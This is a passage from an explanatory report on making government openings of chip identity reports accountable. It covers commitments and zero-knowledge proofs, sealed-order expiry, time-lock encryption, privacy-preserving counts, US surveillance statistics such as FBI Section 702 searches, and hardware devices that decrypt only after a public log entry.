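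If the agency and the company collude, they can defeat the design by posting nothing or by posting matching lies. Frankle and colleagues then rely on a trial judge to check the log when the data is used as evidence. This safeguard would be weaker for chips, because many uses of a chip's identity never come before a court.

### Proving a match without showing the order

An agency can also prove that two hidden messages are the same. In the toy example, the judge's commitment to message 5 is 16, with *r* = 4. The agency commits to the same message with its own random number, 7, and gets 18. It then publishes the difference between the random numbers, 4 − 7 = −3, which is equivalent to 8 because the exponents repeat every 11 steps. Anyone can check that 18 × 3⁸ leaves a remainder of 16.

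If the agency had committed to a different message, it would have to know *x* to find a difference that passes this check. Readers still can't tell what the message is, since all eleven possibilities fit both commitments. The agency needs the judge's random number for the subtraction, so the judge includes it in the sealed order. Frankle and colleagues do the same in their system.

Their hash-based commitments don't allow this shortcut. They use SNARKs instead, which are very short zero-knowledge proofs that can cover almost any statement a computer can check. They measured three kinds of statement on a 16-core computer:

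| Statement | Size of the key for checking | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| The poster can open this commitment | 10.6 KB | A few milliseconds |
| These two commitments have the same content | 20.8 KB | A few milliseconds |
| This commitment matches one of 100 others | 1.0 MB | 40 milliseconds |
| This commitment matches one of 1,000 others | 10.2 MB | 338 milliseconds |

Each proof is 287 bytes. Creating one takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and the keys for creating all three kinds take up about a gigabyte. These sizes and times are well within what is practical for an opening log. In the invented example of 40 openings a year, a reader could check a year's worth of the slowest proofs in about 14 seconds.

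The setup is a bigger concern than the computation the proofs require. Anyone who knows the random values used to generate the keys can produce valid-looking proofs of false statements. Frankle and colleagues propose that several institutions, such as the Supreme Court and the courts' administrative office, generate the keys together, which is safe if at least one of them is honest and destroys its share. Chip owners abroad would probably want a participant from outside the United States. Newer proof systems need less setup. *Verifiable Settlement and Pricing for Local Energy Markets* uses one that doesn't require a separate setup for each kind of statement.

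A matching proof shows that the agency stayed within the order, but not that the judge should have signed it. The proofs would still be valid if the judge approved every request. Frankle and colleagues mention "less than" as a possible extension, which could be more useful than plain equality. An opening log could use it to prove that the key holders opened no more reports than the judge allowed, while keeping both numbers secret.

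The design also lets judges add up their orders without pooling their files. When the work came out, MIT CSAIL, the laboratory behind it, said the team was exploring a prototype with specific federal judges.

### When the rules are secret too

Goldwasser and Park (2017), in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, address a harder case, in which the rules are secret too. Their scheme combines commitments, SNARKs and a blockchain to let an agency prove that a secret record complies with a secret rule. It prevents anyone from backdating a record and provides for accountable deletion. It can run on the existing Ethereum blockchain, and a variant charges an agency fees that depend on what its hidden records contain, such as whether they show a violation.

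Chip authorities might well want to keep their rules secret. If the authority opens reports whenever a group of chips goes silent for ten days, a smuggler who knows this will make sure that the chips report on the ninth day. But a rule as loose as "open whatever seems interesting" permits any opening, so proof that the authority followed it shows very little. The proof is more valuable if the authority commits to the rule in advance and a court or an inspector can read it. The authority then can't rewrite the rule after a scandal, and someone outside the authority has judged whether the rule is reasonable.

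### Sealed orders that nobody unsealed

A commitment guarantees that the order an authority discloses is the one it committed to, but it can't make the authority disclose anything. In Frankle and colleagues' protocol, a member of the public asks for an order, and the judge either publishes the text and the random number or refuses with an explanation.

Experience in US courts suggests that orders stay sealed more often because people forget to unseal them than because they refuse to. *In Re Sealing & Non-Disclosure of Pen/Trap/2703(D) Orders* (Smith, 2008) reports a survey by court staff of 4,234 electronic surveillance orders that magistrate judges in Houston issued from 1995 to 2007. The judges had sealed 3,886 of them, almost all "until further order of the court". By 2008, 3,877 of the sealed orders (99.8 per cent) were still secret, many of them years after the investigation had ended.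 *Kudzu in the Courthouse* (Smith, 2009), which also counts other kinds of orders and warrants, gives a total of over 5,000 since 1995 that remained under seal in one federal court.

The orders stayed sealed without any conspiracy because they had no end date and judges almost never had a reason to look at a finished case again. Nobody else was likely to object, because the government had asked for the secrecy, a target can't appeal against an order they have never heard of, and a phone company gets most of its costs back and has little to gain from challenging an order.

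Houston may not be typical, and Smith's only evidence that it was came from conversations with other magistrate judges. But *Exposing Secret Searches* (Bloch-Wehba, 2017) also finds that surveillance orders frequently stay sealed indefinitely, even when no basis for secrecy remains. Smith estimates that federal judges issued more than 30,000 secret surveillance orders in 2006. The estimate is rough because he extrapolated from the court records of three districts and used data from Houston alone for the share of sealed orders that concerned surveillance.

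Orders to open chip reports might be easier to track because there would be fewer of them. Houston's judges issued about 330 surveillance orders a year, roughly eight times the 40 openings in the invented example. But 330 a year is only about one a day, so a small caseload doesn't guarantee that anyone will remember to unseal an order.

Secrecy most affects people who did nothing wrong, because a defendant may learn of the surveillance at trial, while someone who is never charged usually hears nothing. Smith cites a lawsuit in which the Justice Department had to list prosecutions of people whose phones it had located without showing probable cause. The department found 255 over about seven years, during which judges issued thousands of orders allowing such tracking. An honest chip owner whom authorities unmasked would usually not find out either.

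### Making disclosure the default

Smith's own remedy was to begin limiting seals and gag orders to 180 days, with extensions if the investigation was still running or there was another good reason. The 2008 opinion holds that the First Amendment and the common-law right to see court records both rule out indefinite secrecy in ordinary cases, although a magistrate judge's decision doesn't bind other courts.

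An end date in a public log lets readers see when an authority has missed its deadline. If the date passes and neither the order nor a renewal appears beside the entry, the authority is overdue. A journalist could list the overdue entries with a few lines of code. The key holders could also agree to refuse new requests from any office on that list, which would give the office a practical reason to meet its deadlines.

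Deadlines still fail if they are too easy to renew. Federal wiretap law requires the authorities to notify a target within 90 days after the surveillance ends, unless a judge postpones the notice for good cause. According to Smith, officials came to treat the 90-day maximum as a minimum, and judges routinely granted postponements.

Every renewal should therefore need a fresh order with its own log entry, linked to the original. Smith says an order to seal a file should contain findings that justify the secrecy, an explanation of why blacking out a few details wouldn't be enough, and a time limit. The authority could keep the reasons secret by publishing only a new commitment to them, but the number of renewals would still be public. With 180-day seals, hiding an order for ten years would take about twenty renewals, and the judge signing each one could see all the earlier ones.

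The same time limit should apply whatever the legal basis for the opening. In many US districts, prosecutors avoided the weaker secrecy rules for stored data by combining those requests with phone-monitoring requests, which courts seal automatically. If one type of chip order had a longer seal, applicants would probably find reasons to use that type.

Publishing the whole order would unmask the chips to everyone. A judge can avoid this by making two commitments, one to the order's legal grounds and scope and one to the owner's identity. When the seal ends, the public receives the text and random number for the first commitment, and only the owner receives those for the second. An owner who wants to complain publicly can then prove what happened.

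US law doesn't consistently require even this private notice. According to Senator Wyden's office (2022), the authorities must eventually notify the targets of wiretaps and bank subpoenas, but not people whose emails, location data or phone records they obtained. The office was summarizing a bill that would require notice in those cases too.

An authority that loses the random number may be unable to disclose its order, and one that doesn't want to disclose can pretend to have lost it. The judge should therefore leave copies of the number with a second court or split it among several custodians. Proving at the time of posting that the judge can open the commitment also rules out the excuse that the entry was never valid. The proof could also help a court compel disclosure. *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* concludes that the US government can force someone to open a commitment when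 it has the commitment and knows that the person can open it. If courts applied the same test to an authority, the log would supply the commitment and the proof would supply much of the evidence that the authority can open it.

### Time-lock encryption

All these remedies depend on someone cooperating when the seal ends. Time-lock encryption avoids this by making the order readable after a set date, even if the authority no longer wants to disclose it.

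The idea dates from 1993, when Tim May proposed it on a mailing list with a trusted third party holding the secret, according to a short history by Gailly and colleagues. In 1996 Rivest, Shamir and Wagner replaced the third party with a puzzle that takes a long series of calculations to solve. Such a puzzle sets the opening date only roughly, because the date depends on how fast the solver's computer is and whether somebody keeps it running.

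Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler (2023), in *tlock*, built a working version that follows the calendar. It uses the League of Entropy, a network of organisations that jointly sign a round number at regular intervals and publish each signature. The encryption method is designed so that the signature on a round number is also the key to every message that anyone has encrypted for that round. For a sealed order, the process would go like this:

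1. The judge works out which round number will come up on the date when the seal should end.
2. The judge encrypts the order and the commitment's random number for that round, using the network's public key, and posts the result in the log.
3. On the date, the network publishes its signature for the round, as it does for every other round. It doesn't know that the order exists.
4. Anyone can decrypt the order and check it against the commitment.

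Gailly and colleagues list embargoed legal documents among the possible uses. The encryption only has to stay secure until the release date, so the case for perfect hiding is weaker here than for an order that may never be disclosed.

Readers must trust the network instead of the authority. The design allows for any individual member being malicious, according to the abstract of a talk at NIST, the US standards agency. But if enough members colluded, they could produce future signatures today and read every sealed order. If the network shut down before the disclosure date, the orders would stay locked. An authority could also encrypt gibberish, which readers would discover only on the disclosure date, too late to recover the order from the log. The key holders should therefore check the encrypted copy against the order before they open any report.

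The main drawback is that nobody can extend the seal. The log is public, so anyone may have a copy of the encrypted order, and the key becomes public on schedule. Sometimes an extension is clearly justified. Smith accepts that disclosure could still endanger somebody's life after an investigation has closed, and some smuggling cases may run longer than the judge expected.

A compromise is to use the time lock only as an outer limit. An order could have an ordinary 180-day seal that a judge can renew, plus an encrypted copy that opens after, say, ten years. The copy could include only the legal grounds, the requesting office and the number of reports, without the names of owners or informants. An authority that forgot the order, lost the random number or refused to cooperate could then delay disclosure of those facts but not prevent it. Officials may still resist because they can't take the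 information back, though they would probably accept a longer time lock more readily than a shorter one.

### What timing and metadata give away

Even a perfectly hidden order leaves a visible, dated entry. Suppose a smuggler ships chips on Monday and a new entry appears on Tuesday. In the invented example of 40 openings a year, spread at random, only about one day in ten has an entry. If an investigation of this smuggler would certainly have produced an entry on Tuesday, seeing one raises the odds that the smuggler is under investigation nearly tenfold.

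Publishing in batches weakens the signal, because more periods contain an entry by chance:

| Entries appear | Periods with at least one entry by chance | Increase in the smuggler's odds |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 10% | 9.6 times |
| Weekly | 54% | 1.9 times |
| Monthly | 96% | 1.04 times |

If the key holders may act only after the entry is public, publishing entries in monthly batches could delay an urgent case by weeks. Hours probably matter less often in tracing smuggled chips than in a kidnapping, so weekly batches seem tolerable, perhaps with a faster route for emergencies.

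Frankle and colleagues worry that the commitments could reveal where surveillance is happening as well as when. In an area with little crime, news that a particular judge has approved surveillance could be enough to alert a gang. They suggest that a regional appeals court could post the commitments on behalf of its judges. Alternatively, judges could use group signatures, the same tool that hides one chip among many, or ring signatures, which are similar but have no opening authority. Readers would then know that some judge in the region had signed, but not which one.

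The proofs also reveal the length of the hidden message, so an agency should pad every message to the same size. If some seals last longer than others, the difference may reveal the type of case, which is another reason to use a single standard period. A renewal shows that somebody still wants the order kept secret, and a suspect who has guessed which entry is theirs will notice it.

A proof that a request matches a particular order also links the two entries, showing readers when the judge approved the request and how quickly the agency acted. The one-among-many proof avoids this by showing only that the request matches some order in a list. It works well for a court system with thousands of orders. But with only 40 orders a year, a list of last month's orders contains three or four, and a list of 100 goes back two and a half years.

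Dummy entries, which are commitments to a blank page, could pad a small log. Perfect hiding makes them indistinguishable from real entries until the seal ends and the judge reveals their contents. The drawback is that until then, readers can't tell from the entries alone how many openings took place.

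## Publishing how many openings took place

An authority that pads its log with dummy entries, or hides how many reports each order covers, can make up for this by publishing totals. A yearly total lets chip owners see whether unmasking is rare or routine without warning any particular smuggler. But there can be several correct ways to count openings, and the resulting totals may differ by thousands.

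### One order, 5,000 reports

In the invented example of 200,000 chips, authorities open 40 reports in an ordinary year, each under its own court order. The next year, courts issue 40 similar orders and one more that lets an agency open 5,000 reports. The agency sends these reports to the key holders in ten requests. The 5,000 reports turn out to come from 400 chips belonging to three companies.

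| Unit of count | Ordinary year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 40 | 41 |
| Requests to the key holders | 40 | 50 |
| Reports opened | 40 | 5,040 |
| Chips identified | 40 | 440 |
| Owners affected | 25 | 28 |

An authority that publishes only the number of orders would announce a rise of 2.5 per cent, because the 5,000 reports would count as one order. Publishing the number of reports as well would reveal bulk opening, and publishing the number of owners would show how widely the authority is looking, which matters more to a company worried about its trade secrets.

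The number of reports is easier to check than the number of chips or owners. The key holders' equipment can count reports as it processes them, without learning which chips they came from. Only whoever combines the key holders' results sees the identities. If the agency does this, the numbers of chips and owners have to come from the agency itself, even though the count is meant to keep it in check.

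In US foreign-intelligence surveillance, counting court orders gives a far smaller number than counting targets. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies make US companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the categories of intelligence once a year, and the agencies then choose the targets. According to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, the court issued one order in 2023, under which the agencies had an estimated 268,590 targets. In 2025 it issued three orders, including one refusal, and the number of targets was 349,823.

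The number of orders and the amount of data collected can also move in opposite directions. Under a separate power to obtain business records, the number of orders fell from eight in 2024 to three in 2025, while the number of identifiers that agencies collected under them, such as phone numbers and email addresses, rose from 63,260 to 268,369.

Even the word "order" needs a definition. ODNI counts each renewal as a new order but doesn't count amendments, including those that add a newly discovered account. If an opening authority used the same rule, a judge could amend an order to cover the building next door without changing the yearly figure. For Section 702, the federal courts' administrative office counts every category the court approves, while ODNI counts the order approving them, so two official reports can give different numbers for the same decision.

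The closest existing parallel to opening a chip report is probably what US agencies call unmasking. Their intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a phrase such as "a U.S. person", and a reader who needs the name can ask for it. In 2025 the agencies received 14,174 requests, approved 13,380 at least in part and refused 239 outright, with one agency's figures still missing. An opening authority should publish refusals too, since a court that approves every request may not be checking them carefully.

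A request can cover several names, so ODNI also counts the names for part of this activity. The National Security Agency revealed 12,873 identities from Section 702 reports at other agencies' request in 2024, and 24,487 in 2025. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign hackers targeting critical infrastructure. Publishing the size of the largest case next to the total would let readers tell one big investigation from a general rise.

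### Adding up figures that nobody reveals

Sometimes several bodies have to contribute to a total, and some of them won't want to publish their own figures. Suppose courts in three countries approve openings. A court with few cases may fear that its figure will alert the one smuggler it is dealing with. The courts can still produce a correct total with secret shares, which are random-looking numbers that reveal nothing until somebody combines all of them. (The shares of the opening key are similar, except that any three of the five are enough.)

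Say the courts approved 12, 7 and 21 openings. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 100. Each court picks two random numbers from 0 to 99, then chooses a third so that the three add up to its own figure. It sends one number to each of three servers:

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court A | 55 | 83 | 74 | 12 |
| Court B | 31 | 90 | 86 | 7 |
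| Court C | 68 | 4 | 49 | 21 |
| Server's total | 54 | 77 | 9 | **40** |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes only the result. The three results add up to 140, which leaves 40 after subtracting 100. If servers 1 and 2 share their numbers with each other, they know two of court A's numbers, 55 and 83. The third could be anything from 0 to 99, so court A's figure could be too. All three servers together could work out the figure, so at least one has to be honest. A real system would replace 100 with a number larger than any possible total.

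Courts B and C can still together subtract their own figures from 40 and learn that court A approved 12 openings. Cryptography can't prevent this, because the answer follows from the published total. With only two courts, each could work out the other's figure, so the method works best with many participants.

Frankle and colleagues built such a system for the US federal courts in their design for sealed surveillance orders. Each judge splits a figure into twelve shares and sends one to each of twelve regional appeals courts. The judge's computer can then go offline while the appeals courts finish the calculation. The researchers compared this hierarchical version with a flat one, in which every judge's computer takes part throughout, and with a simpler method that takes one round.

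In the one-round method, an analyst gives each participant a random mask. The participants add the masks to their figures and send the results to a facilitator, who sums them. The analyst then subtracts the masks from the sum. This is quick, but the analyst and the facilitator could uncover everyone's figures if they worked together.

| Way of computing a sum | Participants | Time |
|---|---|---|
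| One round, with analyst and facilitator | 400 | Just under 75 seconds |
| Flat | 300 | Nearly 8 minutes |
| Hierarchical | 1,000 | Under 20 seconds |

The time for the hierarchical version covers only the appeals courts' step, after all the shares have arrived. Doubling the number of judges roughly doubles the work in the hierarchical version but quadruples it in the flat one. Frankle and colleagues extrapolate that the one-round method would take about three minutes for the whole federal judiciary.

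They also tested threshold questions, such as how many courts issued more than ten orders for data from Google. These take much longer because the servers have to exchange messages over several rounds instead of just adding up columns. The hierarchical version handled nearly 250 judges in about the time the flat version needed for 35. The large runs took tens of minutes, which is still acceptable for a statistic published once or twice a year. An opening authority could use a threshold question to show whether a single office made most of the requests, which it couldn't do with a total.

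All these tests ran on a single computer with made-up data, so they leave out the delays of a real network. Those delays hardly matter for an opening log with five key holders and a handful of courts. The bigger weakness is that Frankle and colleagues assume courts enter honest figures. The servers add up whatever they receive, so if court A enters 2 instead of 12, the published total will be 30 and the calculation will show no sign of the error.

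### Tying the total to the log

The commitments already in the log can help with false figures. Pedersen commitments have a convenient property: multiplying them together gives a commitment to the sum of their contents. Suppose every log entry includes a commitment to the number of reports its order covers, with zero for a dummy entry. In the small-number arithmetic used earlier for sealed orders (*g* = 2, *h* = 3, remainders after dividing by 23), three entries might look like this:

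| Entry | Reports covered | Random number | Published commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Second order | 1 | 9 | 13 |
| Dummy | 0 | 6 | 16 |

At the end of the year, the authority announces that the orders covered four reports and that the random numbers add up to 20, which is equivalent to 9 because the exponents repeat every 11 steps. A reader then does two calculations:

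- 12 × 13 × 16 = 2,496, which leaves 12.
- 2⁴ × 3⁹ also leaves 12.

The match shows that the total agrees with the log without revealing which entry is the dummy. An authority can therefore add dummy entries to its log without hiding the yearly total.

An authority could try to cheat by entering a negative number. In this arithmetic 10 works like −1, so a dummy entry with a hidden 10 would lower the total by one. Each entry therefore also needs a zero-knowledge proof that its number lies in a sensible range. Even then, the total covers only what the orders allowed and omits any reports that the key holders opened without an order.

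### When the true number is small

A small count can reveal a case to its target. If a quarterly table lists openings by country and a smuggler runs the only large data centre in one of those countries, the smuggler can infer from a "1" in that row that the opening probably involved their chips. Authorities commonly make such figures less precise in three ways, each of which also hides something from critics.

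One option is to report the number of openings in bands, such as "0 to 49" instead of 40. US law already has companies report secret national-security demands this way. With wide bands, an authority could hide a nearly fivefold rise from 10 openings to 49, while a rise from 49 to 50 would look like a jump.

Suppression means leaving out any figure below a limit, such as 10, but readers can sometimes work out the missing figure from the others. If a table shows 22 openings for one office, 12 for another, "fewer than 10" for a third and a total of 40, the missing figure must be 6. The authority then has to leave out a second, harmless figure to protect the first. It could also abuse the rule by dividing its openings among so many categories that nearly every figure falls below the limit.

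Adding random noise gives a more precise guarantee. Suppose the authority adds a whole number *k* to the true count, positive or negative, picked with a probability proportional to

e^(−|k|/2)

About a quarter of the time *k* is zero, and 94 per cent of the time it is between −5 and 5. Any published figure is at most 1.65 times as likely if the true count is 41 as if it is 40, and vice versa. Even a smuggler who knows about every other opening therefore can't learn much from the figure about whether there was one more. The public can clearly see a rise from 40 to 80, but not a rise from 40 to 42.

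This guarantee covers only one opened report. Hiding an order to open 5,000 reports would take noise in the thousands, which would make an ordinary year's count of 40 meaningless. An authority shouldn't hide such an order anyway, since exposing bulk opening is the count's most important use. It also shouldn't choose the noise by itself, because it could subtract 8 from the count and claim the number was random. The servers that add up the shares could generate the noise together. They should do this only once per figure, since anyone could average repeated releases with fresh noise and recover the true number.

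National totals may not need blurring. ODNI publishes exact totals even when they are very small. It reported that in 2025 the court issued one order for devices that record which numbers or addresses a target contacts, and that the order covered one target, who was not an American. That target can learn little from a figure that covers the whole country and a whole year. The same should hold for a yearly total of 40 openings among 200,000 chips, so bands and noise would be needed only for breakdowns by place or month. Frankle and colleagues likewise advise against publishing too often, because readers could match frequent figures to particular investigations.

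### Checking one count against another

Exact figures also let readers compare counts that different people keep. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the log shows 40 openings in a year. Each opening uses exactly three key holders, so the key holders' own records should show 120 contributions:

contributions = 3 × openings

The five key holders report 31, 28, 26, 22 and 19 contributions, which add up to 126. Dividing by three gives 42 openings, so two are missing from the log. The key holders could use secret shares to publish the total without revealing their individual figures.

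Individual figures offer extra clues. A key holder contributes to each opening at most once, so a figure of 43 contributions from one holder would be enough to point to at least three missing openings. A total that doesn't divide by three is also suspicious. For example, if three key holders secretly open a report and only one of them records it, the total becomes 121.

The check fails if all three key holders leave an opening out of their records. Suppose the same three carry out both of the missing openings and none of them records a contribution. The log still shows 40 openings and the records show 120 contributions, so the two agree. A thief using stolen shares wouldn't change the figures either. The check detects carelessness and disagreement among key holders, which are probably more common than collusion by all three but also less dangerous.

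It can also raise false alarms, for example if a machine crashes halfway through an opening and starts again, or if a fourth key holder joins as a backup. Each opening therefore needs its own number, so that the key holders can leave out repeats and explain extra contributions. Errors can also cancel out. If a key holder forgets to record three genuine contributions, the missing entries offset the three that participants recorded for a secret opening.

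The comparison doesn't work if the figures are given as ranges or with added noise. A range of 100 to 149 contributions fits anything from 34 to 49 openings, and noise of up to five in either count could easily hide a gap of two.

### The Wiretap Report and company figures

Two sets of US surveillance figures look as though they should serve as a check on each other. The federal courts' administrative office publishes a yearly Wiretap Report, which breaks down orders by state and type of crime. Technology companies voluntarily publish their own figures. Microsoft, for example, reported 9,907 requests from US law enforcement in 2016, affecting 24,288 users, according to Frankle and colleagues.

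As expected, these totals don't match the Wiretap Report's. The report covers orders that let investigators listen in on communications, while the companies' totals cover requests for many kinds of user data. The courts count orders and the companies count requests, so an order that investigators serve on two companies appears once in the report and twice in the companies' totals. The periods also differ, since Google and Microsoft publish every six months.

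A large gap between the two sets could mean that the courts' report omits some orders, or only that the two sides count different things, and outsiders can't tell which from the totals. Smith, the magistrate judge, complained that neither Congress nor the public could accurately judge the extent of electronic surveillance. Frankle and colleagues say the existing reports show only the faintest outlines of this surveillance.

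The courts, the agency and the key holders could publish comparable counts if they first agreed on what counts as one opening, what period each report covers and how to count repeats. They would also need to use the same order number on all their records of an order. Auditors could then trace a gap between the counts to particular orders instead of arguing about definitions.

### The count of FBI searches

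The FBI's searches of Section 702 data are a better test of whether a published count can be trusted, because official reviews have revealed much about how the FBI counts them. Under Section 702, agencies may target only foreigners abroad, but they also collect what those foreigners write and say to Americans. The FBI can search its share of the data for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant.

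The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, after attempts at a temporary extension failed in Congress, as reported in ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Collection continues under an approval the court gave in March. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that this approval lasts until 17 March 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a news report from 4 December. As of 18 November, Congress hadn't decided whether to restore the law through the annual defence bill, which may also include the Chip Security Act.

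The published figures fell steeply and then rose a little. The first figure below comes from Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, an article that favours a warrant requirement. The others are in *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet:

| Year | FBI searches for Americans | Changes to rules or counting |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | During the year, the FBI stopped including Section 702 data by default |
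| 2022 | 119,383 | The count now leaves out repeated searches |
| 2023 | 57,094 | From September, a lawyer must approve every batch of searches |
| 2024 | 5,518 | From April, a new law requires approval for every search |
| 2025 | 7,413 | First full year under the new law |

The first two rows aren't comparable. The FBI used to count every search, but from the 2022 figure onwards it counts each search term once, however often it's used. By the old method, the 2022 figure was around 200,000, so the new method alone seems to have cut it by about two-fifths. Just Security describes the new figure as an approximation of how many Americans the FBI searched for. ODNI cautions against reading it that way, since one person might have ten search terms, including a passport number and several email addresses.

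A change in software also cut the number of searches. Until 2021, the FBI's systems included Section 702 data in a search unless the user excluded it. The Justice Department then had the FBI reverse the default, so that users had to ask for the data. The surveillance court saw a "precipitous decline" in searches over the next three months and found no other apparent explanation, according to the Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). Many of the earlier searches had been accidental, so the millions of searches counted in 2021 overstate how often agents deliberately looked for Americans in this data.

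The new law of April 2024 also requires a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for an American in advance, and the FBI has so far allowed only lawyers to do so. It banned searches purely for evidence of a crime, with a few exceptions. It required the Justice Department to audit every search for an American within 180 days, though this duty was due to end no later than 20 April 2026. The law also wrote existing FBI practices into statute, such as requiring a written reason for each search.

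It is unclear how much of the fall from 57,094 to 5,518 was due to the law. The FBI had adopted so many reforms within a few years that DOJ OIG didn't try to measure what each one achieved. A separate question is whether officials also held back because they knew auditors would read their reasons.

Part of the fall may come from how the FBI counts batches, in which a user runs many searches at once. If one term in a batch of 50 concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50 as searches for Americans. Fewer batches therefore mean a lower count, even if agents look up as many Americans as before. The FBI ran 51 batches in the spring of 2022, one in the autumn of 2023 and none the following winter. It has since resumed them in small numbers, and ODNI reports 3,486 approved batch searches in the latest year.

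Other errors lower the count. In the year after the new law, Justice Department lawyers reviewed about 11,000 searches that FBI staff had labelled as not concerning Americans, and found that 66 of them did. That is only 0.6 per cent, but the FBI runs far more of these searches than searches labelled as concerning Americans. The lawyers drew most of the 11,000 from 18 field offices over two or three months each. At that rate, those offices alone would mislabel a few hundred searches for Americans a year. The estimate is shaky, because one person relying on outdated guidance made 37 of the 66 mistakes.

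The most serious gap is a category of searches that the FBI never counted. According to Just Security, the Justice Department's National Security Division learned in August 2024 of an "advanced filter function" in the FBI's software. An agent reading a foreign target's communications could pick a name from a list of the people in contact with that target and see that person's messages. Agents could plainly use this to search for Americans, but the FBI didn't regard it as a search, so it kept no count. Agents probably skipped the required approvals and written reasons as well.

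The Justice Department took several months to decide whether these were searches, and the FBI didn't switch the function off until early 2025. As a result, the figures for 2024 and 2025 are incomplete, and earlier ones may be too. Nobody can say by how much, because the division told the court that it had no access to the historical data needed to check whether the searches were proper. The article comes from campaigners for a warrant requirement, but its account of the tool relies on what the government told the court.

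This also limits what the inspector general's review can establish. DOJ OIG reports that 98.6 per cent of 9,089 searches complied with the rules in the year after the law passed. The 9,089 searches include repeats, which is one reason the total is higher than the published counts. They were the searches that FBI staff had labelled as concerning Americans. Searches through the filter had no such label, so the compliance rate would have been 98.6 per cent even if all of them were improper.

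An opening authority could make the same mistake without meaning to. Suppose its software can check whether any of last month's reports came from a particular company, and answers only yes or no. The software shows no serial numbers, so the staff may believe they haven't opened anything. The safest rule is to count every use of a key share on a report as a contribution to an opening, whatever the software calls it, and to have the key holders' equipment do the counting.

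## Making the log entry a condition of opening

If the key holders' equipment counts every opening, its designers can also make it decrypt nothing until a log entry exists. In *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors*, an essay about police access to encrypted data, Kaptchuk describes the goal as using mathematics to make the master key unusable until there is an audit trail.

There are two ways to make opening depend on a log entry. A sealed device can hold the opening key and check the log before decrypting. Existing technology makes this possible, but chip owners have to trust whoever makes the device. The chip can instead encrypt its identity so that only someone with evidence of a log entry can decrypt it. That would remove the need for a trusted device, but nobody has found a practical way to do it for old reports without relying on another trusted group.

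Suppose a chip signs a report on 3 March 2027, when nobody suspects its owner. In June, customs officers find that a shipment of servers to the same building was full of replicas, and a court approves opening the March report. By then the chip may be in another country or destroyed. Nobody can add a condition to a report already sent, so the system must have made the log entry a condition of opening in March, before anyone knew which reports would matter.

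### A device that checks the log before decrypting

Ryan, who proposed the log of decryption requests discussed earlier, compares the aim to a family compromise. As a teenager going out for the evening, Ryan would leave the destination in a sealed envelope at home. Ryan's parents could open it if Ryan wasn't back on time, but not secretly, because Ryan would see the broken seal.

Encrypted files have no seal to break, so Ryan puts the decryption key in a hardware device that it never leaves. The device also stores a signing key and one hash, H, which is the root of the log as the device last saw it. (In earlier formulas H was the hash function. Here it is Ryan's name for the stored root.) In the invented example, each of the five key holders would have such a device containing their share of the opening key. To open the March report, a key holder would go through these steps:

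1. Ask the device for H.
2. Enter the request, R, in the log.
3. Get the log's new root, H′, from its operator, along with an inclusion proof that R is in the new log and a consistency proof that the new log only added to the old one.
4. Give the device R, H′ and the two proofs.
5. The device checks both proofs. If they pass, it does its part of the decryption and replaces H with H′.

Without the inclusion proof, the key holder could leave out the entry. The consistency proof is also needed because the key holder could otherwise write the entry in a throwaway log and still produce a valid inclusion proof.

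The update in the last step matters just as much. Suppose the log has 120 entries and the device never updates H. The key holder could add entry 121 to a private copy, open the report, and then return to the public log. The device would accept the public log because it also extends the first 120 entries. If the device updates H, it will reject every later log that doesn't contain the secret entry.

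The device must also check that the entry matches the report it is about to decrypt. A plain hash of the encrypted identity could tip off a smuggler, so the entry could instead contain a commitment to the report. The key holder would give the device the report and the commitment's random number, and the device would check them against the entry, while the public would see only the commitment.

None of these rules tests whether a request is proper. If the key holders log a request to open one report from each of the 200,000 chips, a device that follows only these rules will open all 200,000. Ryan leaves who may request decryption, and when, to separate access controls. For chips, the obvious additions are to have the device check the judge's signature and limit how many reports it processes in a year.

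### Keeping the device on the public log

The log's operator could still help the key holders by using a split view to keep their devices on a private log. Ordinary readers can compare checkpoints with each other, but Ryan points out that a device can't reliably do this. It sits in a key holder's building, so the people it is supposed to restrain handle every message to or from it.

This is why Ryan has the device sign its current H together with a fresh value, v. Readers then ask the log's operator for a consistency proof between H and the root of the public log. The operator can't produce this proof if the device has accepted an entry that isn't in the public log.

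The value v must be one that nobody could have predicted. Suppose v were only the date. On 1 March, while the device was still on the public log, a dishonest key holder could make it sign every date until the end of the year together with the root of the first 120 entries. The next day the key holder could move the device to a private log and start opening reports. Readers would still receive a signature with the right date every morning, so the device would appear idle.

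Adding the day's stock exchange figure prevents this. Alternatively, Ryan suggests combining random numbers from users. A chip owner who contributes a number and finds it among those the device signed knows that the signature is fresh without relying on anyone else's figures.

Once a device has accepted a private entry, it can't return to the public log, so readers who check months later would still find the problem, unless somebody has reset the device's memory.

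A key holder could copy the device's memory, open a report on a private log, and then restore the copy, which would reset H to its old value. The device would then rejoin the public log and pass every later check. Kotla, Rodeheffer and colleagues (2012), in *Pasture*, dealt with a similar problem on laptops. They wanted to let people download rented films or patient records and open them offline, but stop them from lying later about which ones they had opened.

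Pasture uses a type of security chip that was already in more than 200 million computers at the time. The chip keeps a running hash of the access log in a register, and a decryption key works only when that hash covers the entry for that access. Restarting the computer clears the register, so a dishonest user could then rebuild the log without the latest entries. To prevent this, Pasture saves the register's last value in protected memory at shutdown. After a restart, the keys work only once a trusted program has confirmed that the register matches the saved value.

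Opening a file takes about half a second, mostly because the security chip is slow. Kotla and colleagues assume that the user can't break into the security chip, which is reasonable for someone renting a film but less so for a government agency.

Pasture also has a rule that a user whose device is lost or destroyed automatically fails the audit. An opening authority should adopt this rule. If three key holders report that their devices burned in a fire, nobody can find out what those devices decrypted, and owners should assume they were used to unmask chips.

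### Who makes the device

Everything so far depends on the device working as its maker promises. Ryan suggests that an international coalition of companies with reputations to protect could make it.

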